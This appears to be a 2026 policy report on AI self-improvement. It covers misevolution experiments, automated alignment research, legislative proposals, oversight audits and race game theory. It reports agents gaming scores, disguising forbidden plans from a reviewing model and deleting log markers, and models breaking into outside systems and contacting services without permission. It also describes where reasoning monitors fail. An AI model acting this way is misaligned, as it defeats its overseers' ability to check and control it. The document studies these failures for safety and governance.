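In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. More than 60% of the time, models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the records, no model did this. But the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test shows how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often an agent would build one by itself.

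An agent that reuses its own tools can carry a mistake from one job to the next. One agent wrote a tool that removed personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents that had made a tool in the first task acted unsafely 65.5% of the time in the second, on average. Some of the tools were faulty, and in other cases the agent used a sound tool without proper checks.

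Agents were also too willing to adopt other people's tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. An instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%. Self-evolution doesn't explain all of these mistakes, since an agent that discarded its tools after each task would still make some of them.

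Some changes that look harmless can make a system less safe. An automatic search for a better programming workflow began with a single step and ended with a design that makes three attempts and picks the best. Given a harmful request, the selection step could choose the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents use much the same technique.

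The table gives results for this workflow and for a coding agent that had drawn lessons from three rounds of real bug reports. Shao and colleagues tested both on requests to write harmful code.

| Agent | Measure | Before evolving | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory agent (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory agent | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
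| Evolved workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Evolved workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Telling the memory agent to treat its memories as a reference and not as rules restored only about a quarter of its lost refusals. Adding a safety reminder to the workflow's picking step also restored only about a quarter. Extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from one of the models that had trained itself from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself.

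In these experiments, "unsafe" mostly means that an agent obeys a harmful request or handles data carelessly. People who want the law to come first are most afraid of something very different, a system that pursues its own aims and resists correction. But refusals are among the easiest parts of safety to measure. If an agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests while its developer tracks only its programming score, it could also lose safeguards that are harder to notice.

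### Learning from ordinary work

Later experiments suggest that this can happen without a hostile user or bad material. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps of self-evolution and found that they became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience. The decline came mainly from experience of carrying out tasks, and agents behaved less safely the more strongly that experience encouraged them to act.

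*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving agents with fixed ones. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional person and had access to 89 files, including emails, appointments, health records and finances. An evolving agent first did five ordinary tasks. It got feedback on its performance but not on safety, and could revise its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then stopped it from changing further and gave it five safety tests, each of which it could complete safely. For example, an agent might learn to gather every relevant record before a medical appointment. That habit helps with the appointment but would breach the person's privacy if the next request came from their employer.

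The experiment used 48 such sequences and three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents. But they failed 43.9% of the 720 safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none.

That contrast is much less dramatic than it looks, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that a fixed agent would pass and an evolved one would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the evolved agents failed 32% and the fixed ones 24%. Even this gap may be exaggerated, since the search kept rewriting tests to bring out a difference. Evolution sometimes helped, as the fixed agent failed 242 tests that the evolved one passed, though the reverse happened on 514. Evolving seems to have made the agents noticeably more useful and somewhat less safe.

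Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent answers. With Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. A tool's code can be at fault even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless. For example, one agent had written a tool that hid private details only on request.

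These studies cover one agent at a time, but a company that automated its research would run thousands. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

### Using AI to make AI safer

If agents can search for changes that raise a programming score, they can also search for changes that raise a safety score. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described in *A3* an agent that reduced several faults in language models with little human help, including sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether alignment research could keep up now that models help to build their successors.

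In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a much larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set agents to work on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and making up facts. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, choose a training method and describe it in writing before it had any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

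The score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. To combine *n* benchmarks, the program multiplied the shares closed and took the *n*th root. If an agent closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but this method gives it zero. So an agent can't win by exploiting one easy test. This precaution seems to have mattered, because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

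According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost only about $4 an hour.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

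More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. That seems at odds with reviewers rejecting the two AI-written NeurIPS papers for poor judgement. The difference is probably that these agents could see from a clear score when an idea had failed.

The study rejected any fix that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check could miss a loss of about 11 percentage points. All ten reported fixes made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

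Opus 4.8 later searched the records of the automated safety researchers and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others tried to deceive the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the reported results came from cheating. But the monitor was the same model as the agents that cheated, and it relied on them revealing their plans in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

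The test closest to recursive self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to align a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus after Anthropic's full training.

This is an impressive result for a weaker model, but Opus was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half of what a doubling in algorithmic efficiency usually adds. Sonnet could write training examples but not invent new training methods, and Chen and colleagues used an automated audit to judge the result. They also didn't test whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks. That is one of the most important things to find out, because self-training weakened the models' safety in the misevolution experiments.

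### A fixed test for every change

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, repeated this sort of safety training over several rounds. In each round, automated attackers try to make the current model give harmful answers. The system then tries several ways of training against the attacks that worked and keeps the best new version, provided that it passes a fixed test:

- Attacks succeed less often than against the current version.
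- The model still answers harmless requests about as often as the *original* did.
- It still follows instructions about as well as the *original* did.

Comparing each version with the original keeps small losses from adding up. Suppose the test allows a loss of 2 percentage points. If each version only had to stay within 2 points of the one before, the model could lose 10 points in five rounds without failing. When each version is compared with the original, the model fails once its total loss exceeds 2 points.

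Zheng and colleagues then tried an attack that hadn't been part of the training, one that runs over a whole conversation and adapts to the model's replies.

| Model | Rounds accepted | Attacks that succeeded before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% |

All four models ended up safer against this attack than the best of four frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 56.7%. But an attacker who succeeds 17% of the time can keep trying. Ministral's score on a hard science test also fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, which the fixed test missed because it didn't measure scientific reasoning. Each run stopped when no new version passed, as it should, but this also means the gains ran out after one to three rounds.

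ReSI is self-improvement only in a loose sense, because the model that became safer didn't design its own training. An older model, GPT-4o, proposed and refined it. Anthropic's agents didn't change their own weights either. In both studies, the improved model never became the researcher for the next round, so neither study shows whether a well-aligned model would pass its alignment on to its successors, or whether small faults would grow over many generations.

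Both studies also depended on tests that the agents couldn't change. Open-ended RSI would have no fixed test, and the agent that removed the markers is a small example of what could go wrong. People also had to know what to test for. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new, so automated researchers have nothing to measure their progress against. They also worry that alignment will advance more slowly than capability, because the harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment take much longer.

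This evidence weakens the case for stopping everything. A ban on AI that trains or modifies other AI would end the most promising safety work along with the dangerous research. Amodei's exemption for safety work would avoid this but would be hard to enforce, because the same agents would be doing capability research if someone gave them a programming benchmark instead of a safety one.

### The incidents of 2026

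The published experiments mostly used small models or isolated environments, and none is known to have hurt anyone. The harm came from the companies' own training and testing, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had contacted an outside service without permission. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it couldn't find a single root cause. It has since added tests for this behaviour.

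These incidents show that a model can cause harm before release, and that careful tests can miss serious faults even in a model that isn't changing. None of the systems involved had rewritten itself, so a law that covered only self-modifying systems would have missed every incident. A law that applied only at release would also have missed them all.

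## Whether a rule can define and check self-improvement

A law against self-improving AI has to define which systems it covers, and someone has to be able to tell when a company has built one. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill he had introduced with Sanders. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the broader bill mentions RSI only once and never defines it. The definition would matter even more in a skinny bill, which would contain little else.

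### Four cases and three wordings

One way to test a definition is to try it on cases where most people would agree about the right answer. Here are four:

1. A program searches for a better model design. It tries thousands of arrangements of a neural network, trains each one briefly and keeps the best. Researchers were doing this before ChatGPT existed.
2. A university's small model writes its own training notes and updates its own weights, as SEAL does.
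3. A coding agent rewrites its own tools while its language model stays frozen, like the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).
4. A frontier model runs the training of its successor. It picks the data, starts the runs and decides which result to keep.

Only the last is close to what most people fear, so a good rule would stop or slow it and leave the other three alone.

The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first, according to Reason, covers any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Another is a system's ability to modify its own functions.

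Khanna's wording is known from a summary he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that alter their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls unprompted. Even with federal safeguards in place, a developer would need an agency's approval first. Amodei's waiting period would stop a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to build later ones.

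| Case | Sanders–Casar precursor clause | Khanna's ban | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a better design | Probably stops it, because the program automates part of AI research | Allows it, unless the winning design runs the next search | Allows it, unless a new frontier model runs the search |
| University model that updates its weights | Stops it, because the model modifies its own functions | Probably stops it, because the model trains itself | Allows it |
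| Coding agent that rewrites its tools | Stops it, for the same reason | Probably stops it, because each version builds the next | Allows it, if the agent runs on an older model |
| Frontier model that trains its successor | Stops it | Stops it if no person takes part, otherwise unclear | Allows it after the wait |

The Sanders–Casar clause stops the dangerous case, but it also stops the other three and probably much ordinary software. It applies to what a system *can* do, whatever people use it for. A general coding model that can speed up AI research still has that capacity when a hospital uses it to tidy up patient records. The sponsors state in their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces, that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models frontier developers have today. A court might disagree by reading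 "automate the process" as automating all of it. But companies would have to guess how a court would read the clause, and executives who recklessly guessed wrong could go to prison.

The scope of Khanna's ban depends on whether its two conditions are joined by "or" or "and". In Stan's account, the ban covers a model that improves itself *or* changes its core objectives. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input. If the bill uses "and", SEAL and the DGM would be legal, because people set their objectives. A frontier model that trained its successor towards a goal the company had chosen might be legal too, which would defeat the ban's purpose.

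Khanna told NBC that he means AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings", and that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That explanation doesn't settle the definition. SEAL has been writing its own training material since 2025, although people still supply the texts and run the procedure. A company's lawyers would also point out that a frontier model building a successor isn't training *itself*.

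Only Amodei's wording would exempt the two university projects, but it could also miss a lot of progress inside a frontier developer, such as an older model rewriting its own tools during the wait. It also matters when the wait begins, because developers train models in stages. Freedom Bunker describes Anthropic's trial as applying to a "newly trained" model. Under that wording, a company could use a half-trained version for research and declare the training finished months later. A law would have to cover unfinished versions too.

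A narrower rule might forbid frontier developers to let an AI system start training a more capable model unless a person had approved the plan. It would cover only one of the four cases, the successor. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on something similar in 2024 at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". But an engineer could satisfy the narrower rule by approving every plan without reading it. The rule would be good only if someone could check how much of the work people still do and whether they understand the rest.

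### Counting how much of the research AI does

In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe measurement good enough for governance as the field's most neglected area. The most detailed attempt to supply it is by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who propose 14 measures. Some track how far AI has taken over the research, and some track how fast AI is progressing. The rest concern what they call the oversight gap:

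oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work than people can read, and staff who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them more continuously than human employees would accept.

These are five of the measures, with the main weakness of each:

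| Measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberate sabotage that the company's monitoring catches in a drill | Whether the monitoring works | An AI under orders to sabotage may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of human review | Whether review is keeping up | The count includes only defects that somebody finds |
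| AI's part in major decisions, from staff surveys | Whether AI is starting to set the direction | People may not notice how much they defer to it |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | It also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority the company has handed over | It doesn't show how often AI uses that authority |

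A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff illustrates the fourth weakness. Its computing share is 80%. If it doubles its spending on computing, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

Every measure has a weakness like this, so Chan and colleagues want people to read them together. A growing role for AI in major decisions, along with more frequent defects in its work, would be a much clearer warning than either change alone. They also suggest comparing how much AI speeds up safety teams with how much it speeds up everyone else. That comparison would give regulators some evidence if they had to decide, under Amodei's fifth principle, whether safety had improved enough to match capability.

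Companies would collect most of these figures, since only they have the records. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for four of them: AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, the division of computing power between activities, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Governments might publish only totals for the industry, which would protect trade secrets but hide one reckless company among several careful ones. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources, and could build tools such as time-tracking software for researchers.

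Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want the government to do some of this measuring. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to the July statement by AI company employees. The bill falls well short of a ban, and both sides of the wider argument could use the results.

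An informative figure may still make a poor legal threshold. Anthropic reported that in August Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Suppose a law required a licence once AI led half of a company's tasks. A company where AI led 60 tasks out of 100 would need one. If the company then divided the other 40 into 100 smaller tasks, AI would lead 60 out of 160, or 37.5%, and the company would no longer need a licence even though its research was the same.

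In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that the measures of Chan and colleagues are lagging proxies, and that nobody can say what value would mean too much risk. The first objection is a little unfair, because Chan and colleagues include tests of AI's research ability to get a signal before companies automate the work. The second is right, because none of the 14 measures has a threshold at which a company would have to stop.

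### Asking whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues' alternative, from October 2026, is to test the people. They think the sheer volume of AI's output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more. A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. It would work like this:

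1. Outside auditors with the technical skills of an expert join the company for an extended period and learn its systems, as a new engineer would.
2. They follow the code changes, experiments and coming releases, and watch for signs that staff are reading less of what the agents produce.
3. They choose pieces of work to examine, some at random and some because those signs look bad. The team responsible doesn't know yet.
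4. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The auditors question its members and grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. The company repairs any gap in understanding, and the auditors check the repair. The team can appeal, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
6. A review board compares audits across the company, looks for trends and corrects auditors who have become too strict or too lenient.

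Suppose a team has let agents rewrite the program that filters a model's training data. The auditors would ask the team what the new filter does, why it works that way, what it depends on, how it can fail and how it changed. Team members could open the code or use an AI assistant to find a file, but they couldn't have the assistant analyse the code or answer for them.

The team wouldn't need to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that. No one person would have to know everything, but for each important question about the design, the code or the process, at least one person would need to have understood the matter when the team approved the work and be able to answer thoroughly. Anyone who learned the answer later would have to say so.

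If nobody could explain why the agents had changed a crucial cut-off in the filter, the team would fail. Until the team could explain the change, it would have to stop developing the filter, and the company couldn't release or internally use any system that depended on it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. If the team postponed the meeting past the deadline, its work would go on hold as though it had failed. Individuals wouldn't face discipline, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

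The auditors can't examine everything, so the method relies on sampling. If a fraction *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits in a quarter have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If *f* is 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. If only 1% of the work would fail, 17 audits would have just a 16% chance of finding a failure. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect that a company has generally lost track of its research, but they would probably miss a single change that nobody understood, because finding it requires auditors to know where to look.

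Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects, using between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on changes with traceable AI use as they had left on code in early 2024, before coding agents were common. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments probably stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reviewers seem to be spreading a similar amount of attention over far more code, which is still a problem, but a different one from people no longer caring. Frontier developers may work differently from public projects.

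This approach does well in the four-case test. It would apply to frontier developers, so the university projects could carry on, and it doesn't need a definition of RSI. If a model built its successor without human involvement, no one could have understood the work when the company adopted it, so the successor would fail the audit. The audits would also prevent a company from developing AI faster than its staff could understand what they were approving, however fast the agents worked.

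That is also the reason companies would resist it. In some areas, AI may already review AI's work better than tired humans can. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that, until someone can prove AI review is adequate, it can't replace people who understand the system. A more immediate weakness of their proposal is that nobody has tried it. They want to begin with a pilot at a frontier developer, in which a failure would bring no binding restrictions. The grading rules are immature, and there are few auditors with enough expertise who don't depend on AI companies for income or access.

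### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor of this kind needs to be inside the company, as do the people who would check most of Chan and colleagues' figures. In September, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI followed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would have continuing, "employee-like" access, check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model.

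The promise has proved hard to keep in full. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but writes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". The post credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but they don't give evaluators everything an employee would get. It explains that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, and that giving outsiders that much access is expensive and annoying. This is one sharp critic's account, but the explanation is plausible because the evaluators who know most about AI research may also work with a company's rivals.

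Evaluators also see more than the public does, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review showed. Redactions could be acceptable to a regulator that received the full report, but not to legislators and rival companies, who would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

Partial access might be enough to check some rules and useless for others. To check a waiting period, an evaluator would need the date on which training ended and a record of every job the new model did inside the company afterwards. Logs could supply both. But safety work is exempt, so the evaluator would also have to know what each job was for. An agent that spends a week training a model to follow instructions more faithfully could be doing safety research or improving a product. An evaluator who could read the logs but not the research plans couldn't tell whether the work had broken the rule.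 Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to the written instructions that programmers give to coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore.

It also matters who the evaluators answer to. Khanna's bill would have auditors inside each frontier developer report directly to a new federal agency. In a voluntary arrangement, a company that disliked its evaluators could end their access, so evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues suggest compulsory audits in which the company doesn't choose its auditor. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor OpenAI's includes testing whether staff understand what they approve.

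### The trouble with red lines

An evaluator with full access would still need to know what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify risk thresholds, design ways to monitor systems that can modify themselves, and settle who should do what as the danger rises. The announcement contains no thresholds, and the institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

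The institute expects RSI to arrive through many improvements that build on one another, in the models, their tools and the systems that coordinate agents, rather than through a single breakthrough. If so, there may be no natural place to draw a line. But the law often sets limits where risk rises gradually. It can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, for example, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that speed.

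Some AI researchers doubt that anyone can define red lines that work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one researcher complained that making a red line more concrete leaves it "more decoupled" from the broader danger of an intelligence explosion. In the same survey, 14 of 25 researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, though 25 people are too few to represent the field.

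The proposals in Congress show how hard it is to write a rule that both tracks the danger and can be checked. A characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as the Sanders–Casar bill puts it, is closely tied to the danger, but nobody can tell for certain which systems have one. A limit of 10²⁵ computing operations is easy to check, but an agent that rewrites its own tools can improve a great deal without adding to the count. A road speed limit avoids this problem because speed itself makes a crash worse. Computing power and benchmark scores are only signs of the danger, and once a law depends on them, companies have a reason to change them without reducing the danger.

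One answer is to forbid acts that are dangerous in themselves. Khanna's bill does this by banning models that change their own containment or shutdown controls. That rule is fairly concrete, and it's hard to think of a harmless reason for a model to make such changes unasked. But a list of forbidden acts can miss dangerous ones. In the DGM side experiment, an agent deleted log markers to raise its score. Those markers were neither containment nor shutdown controls, and probably not a "core objective" either. The bill would punish employees who disable logging, but its ban on what models may do, as Stan describes it, doesn't mention logs. Forbidding specific acts also doesn't limit the speed of self-improvement, since a model could build its successor in a week without touching any safeguards.

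Another answer is to use several signs at once, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Suppose that a regulator has three indicators. Each misses 30% of dangerous projects and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated. The regulator could act when any one of them is over its limit, or wait for two:

| The regulator acts when | Dangerous projects missed | Safe projects stopped |
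|---|---|---|
| One particular indicator is over the limit | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the three is over | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three are over | 21.6% | 2.8% |

The three indicators would be most useful if the regulator combined the last two rows of the table. One indicator over the limit would trigger an inspection, which does a safe project little harm, and two would trigger a pause. But the errors of real indicators are correlated. A company that hid its research by moving it to an older model might lower all three at once, and the table would then greatly overstate how much the regulator knew.

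Matching the penalty to the precision of the rule also helps. A rough threshold is good enough if crossing it only leads to an evaluator's inspection. A prison sentence requires more precision, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill attaches its heaviest penalties to some of its least precise words, which makes it vulnerable in court. The sponsors could keep the broad wording for deciding who needs a licence and reserve prison for people who operate without one or lie to the agency. A company might still not know in advance whether the agency would approve its project, but its executives would know which actions could send them to prison.

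The most natural reply to the researcher's complaint is that a regulator could also move the line as the technology changes, so that it still matches the danger. This works if the regulator can keep up. If developers were producing a new model every 60 days, an agency that revised its thresholds once a year would fall six generations behind between revisions, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby.

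The comprehension audit needs less revision than the other instruments, because auditors can keep asking whether somebody at the company can explain the work. But the answer can become a poor measure of danger, because a team may understand a training method perfectly and still be wrong about what the resulting model will do. A team can also understand its work well and still build something dangerous, as the physicists at Los Alamos did with the atomic bomb.

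## What happens if some stop and others do not

The most common objection to waiting for a law is that rivals won't wait. Companies argue that if one developer stops, another will take its customers and build the same thing a few months later. Governments similarly argue that if the United States stops, China will have self-improving AI first, along with the military and economic power that comes with it.

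A national law largely solves the problem of some companies stopping while others continue, because it stops them all on the same day. This is a large part of why developers who have slowed down alone now ask for binding rules. But Congress can't stop a developer in Shenzhen, so the problem is much harder to solve between countries.

### Useless or harmful?

People who object to pausing alone sometimes argue that it would achieve nothing and sometimes that it would make matters worse. These claims depend on different beliefs about the danger. Suppose two developers are working on self-improving AI and the more careful one considers stopping. The table gives illustrative figures for the chance of a catastrophe under three beliefs.

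| Belief about the danger | Both continue | The careful one stops |
|---|---|---|
| Each project is a separate gamble with a 10% risk | 19% | 10% |
| Both use the same methods, and there is a 10% chance that those methods are fatally flawed | 10% | 10% |
| Only the first to finish matters. The careful developer would win and has a 5% risk, while its rival has a 15% risk | 5% | 15% |

If the projects pose independent risks, one developer stopping alone nearly halves the total risk. If they share a flaw, stopping alone achieves at most a delay, which still has some value if safety researchers use the time. Stopping does harm only if the developer that stops is the more careful one and would otherwise have won. Every developer is tempted to believe this about itself. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere in 2026 came from tests run by American companies, which is a reason not to assume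 that American developers are cautious.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. This is an argument that stopping is useless. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, comes closer to arguing that it is harmful. He believes American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

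The table also leaves out who would gain power. An American official might think that a superintelligence perfectly controlled by Beijing would be a disaster. To that official, a pause by the United States alone could be harmful even if it lowered the risk of an accident.

### Two parties and a button

In October 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, held a meeting about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some of the people there described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Others disagreed. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist who attended, worked out when the description is right. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes these assumptions:

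- Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start RSI, as if by pressing a button.
- Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and 0 to the other.
- A single RSI project does an expected damage of *r* to *both* parties, whoever started it.

He first supposes that the damage adds up, so that two projects do 2*r* of damage to each party. A party that starts then gains 1 and adds *r* to its own losses, whatever the other party does, so it should start if *r* is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, so when *r* is above ½ both are worse off than if neither had started. The parties therefore face a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1.

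He then supposes that the damage doesn't add up at all, because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. In that case, once one party has started, the other can't make things worse by joining in.

| Expected damage *r* | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| ¾ | Both start, and both lose (prisoner's dilemma) | Both start, and both gain |
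| 1½ | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects of the other |

Conitzer works through four of these cases, and the other two follow from his formulas. He finds the bottom right case closest to the argument people actually make, that the other side will do it anyway, so we face the risk either way and might as well have the benefits.

Game theorists call this case a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one of them lights candles, everything burns, so the other gains nothing by leaving theirs unlit. Yet it would be strange for both to light candles when both could choose not to. He suggests they might do it out of habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and one day the shops sold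 only huge ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

### The belief that changes the game

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. The next two tables illustrate that middle ground, with larger numbers. A party gains 100 by starting a project, and every party would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A second project adds half as much risk as the first.

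In the first table, one project brings an 8% chance of catastrophe and two bring 12%. Each entry is party A's expected result, and party B faces the same game.

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 100 − 80 = **20** | 100 − 120 = **−20** |
| A waits | **0** | **−80** |

A does better by starting in both columns, and so does B. They both start and get −20, when they could have had 0.

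In the second table, everything is the same except that the parties think RSI is twice as dangerous. One project brings a 16% chance of catastrophe and two bring 24%.

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 100 − 160 = **−60** | 100 − 240 = **−140** |
| A waits | **0** | **−160** |

Now A should wait if B waits, and start only if B starts. The game changes when the parties believe that starting would hurt whoever starts, even without a rival. With these numbers, that happens when the risk from one project passes 10%. If the risk passed 20%, each party would wait whatever the other did. If a catastrophe were a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good, instead of ten, the 10% threshold would fall to 1%.

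Someone who believes that recursive self-improvement is very dangerous has less reason to race than the usual argument suggests. A government that wants to be first because the technology could kill everyone needs to explain how being first would reduce that danger.

But both parties have to hold that belief. If A thinks the risk is 8% and B thinks it is 16%, A will start whatever B does, and B, seeing this, will start too. A would still sign an enforceable ban, because it prefers a payoff of 0 to one of −20, but it would gain by cheating. In the second table, neither side wants to cheat, and each needs only some assurance that the other is waiting.

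In the second table, A should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will too. But these numbers, like Conitzer's, include no special penalty for being left behind. Suppose that waiting while B starts lowers A's payoff by a further 200 because A loses power. A should then wait only if it is at least about 79% sure that B will wait. Fear of losing the race can therefore keep two governments racing even when both think racing is a terrible idea, and good verification could allow them to stop.

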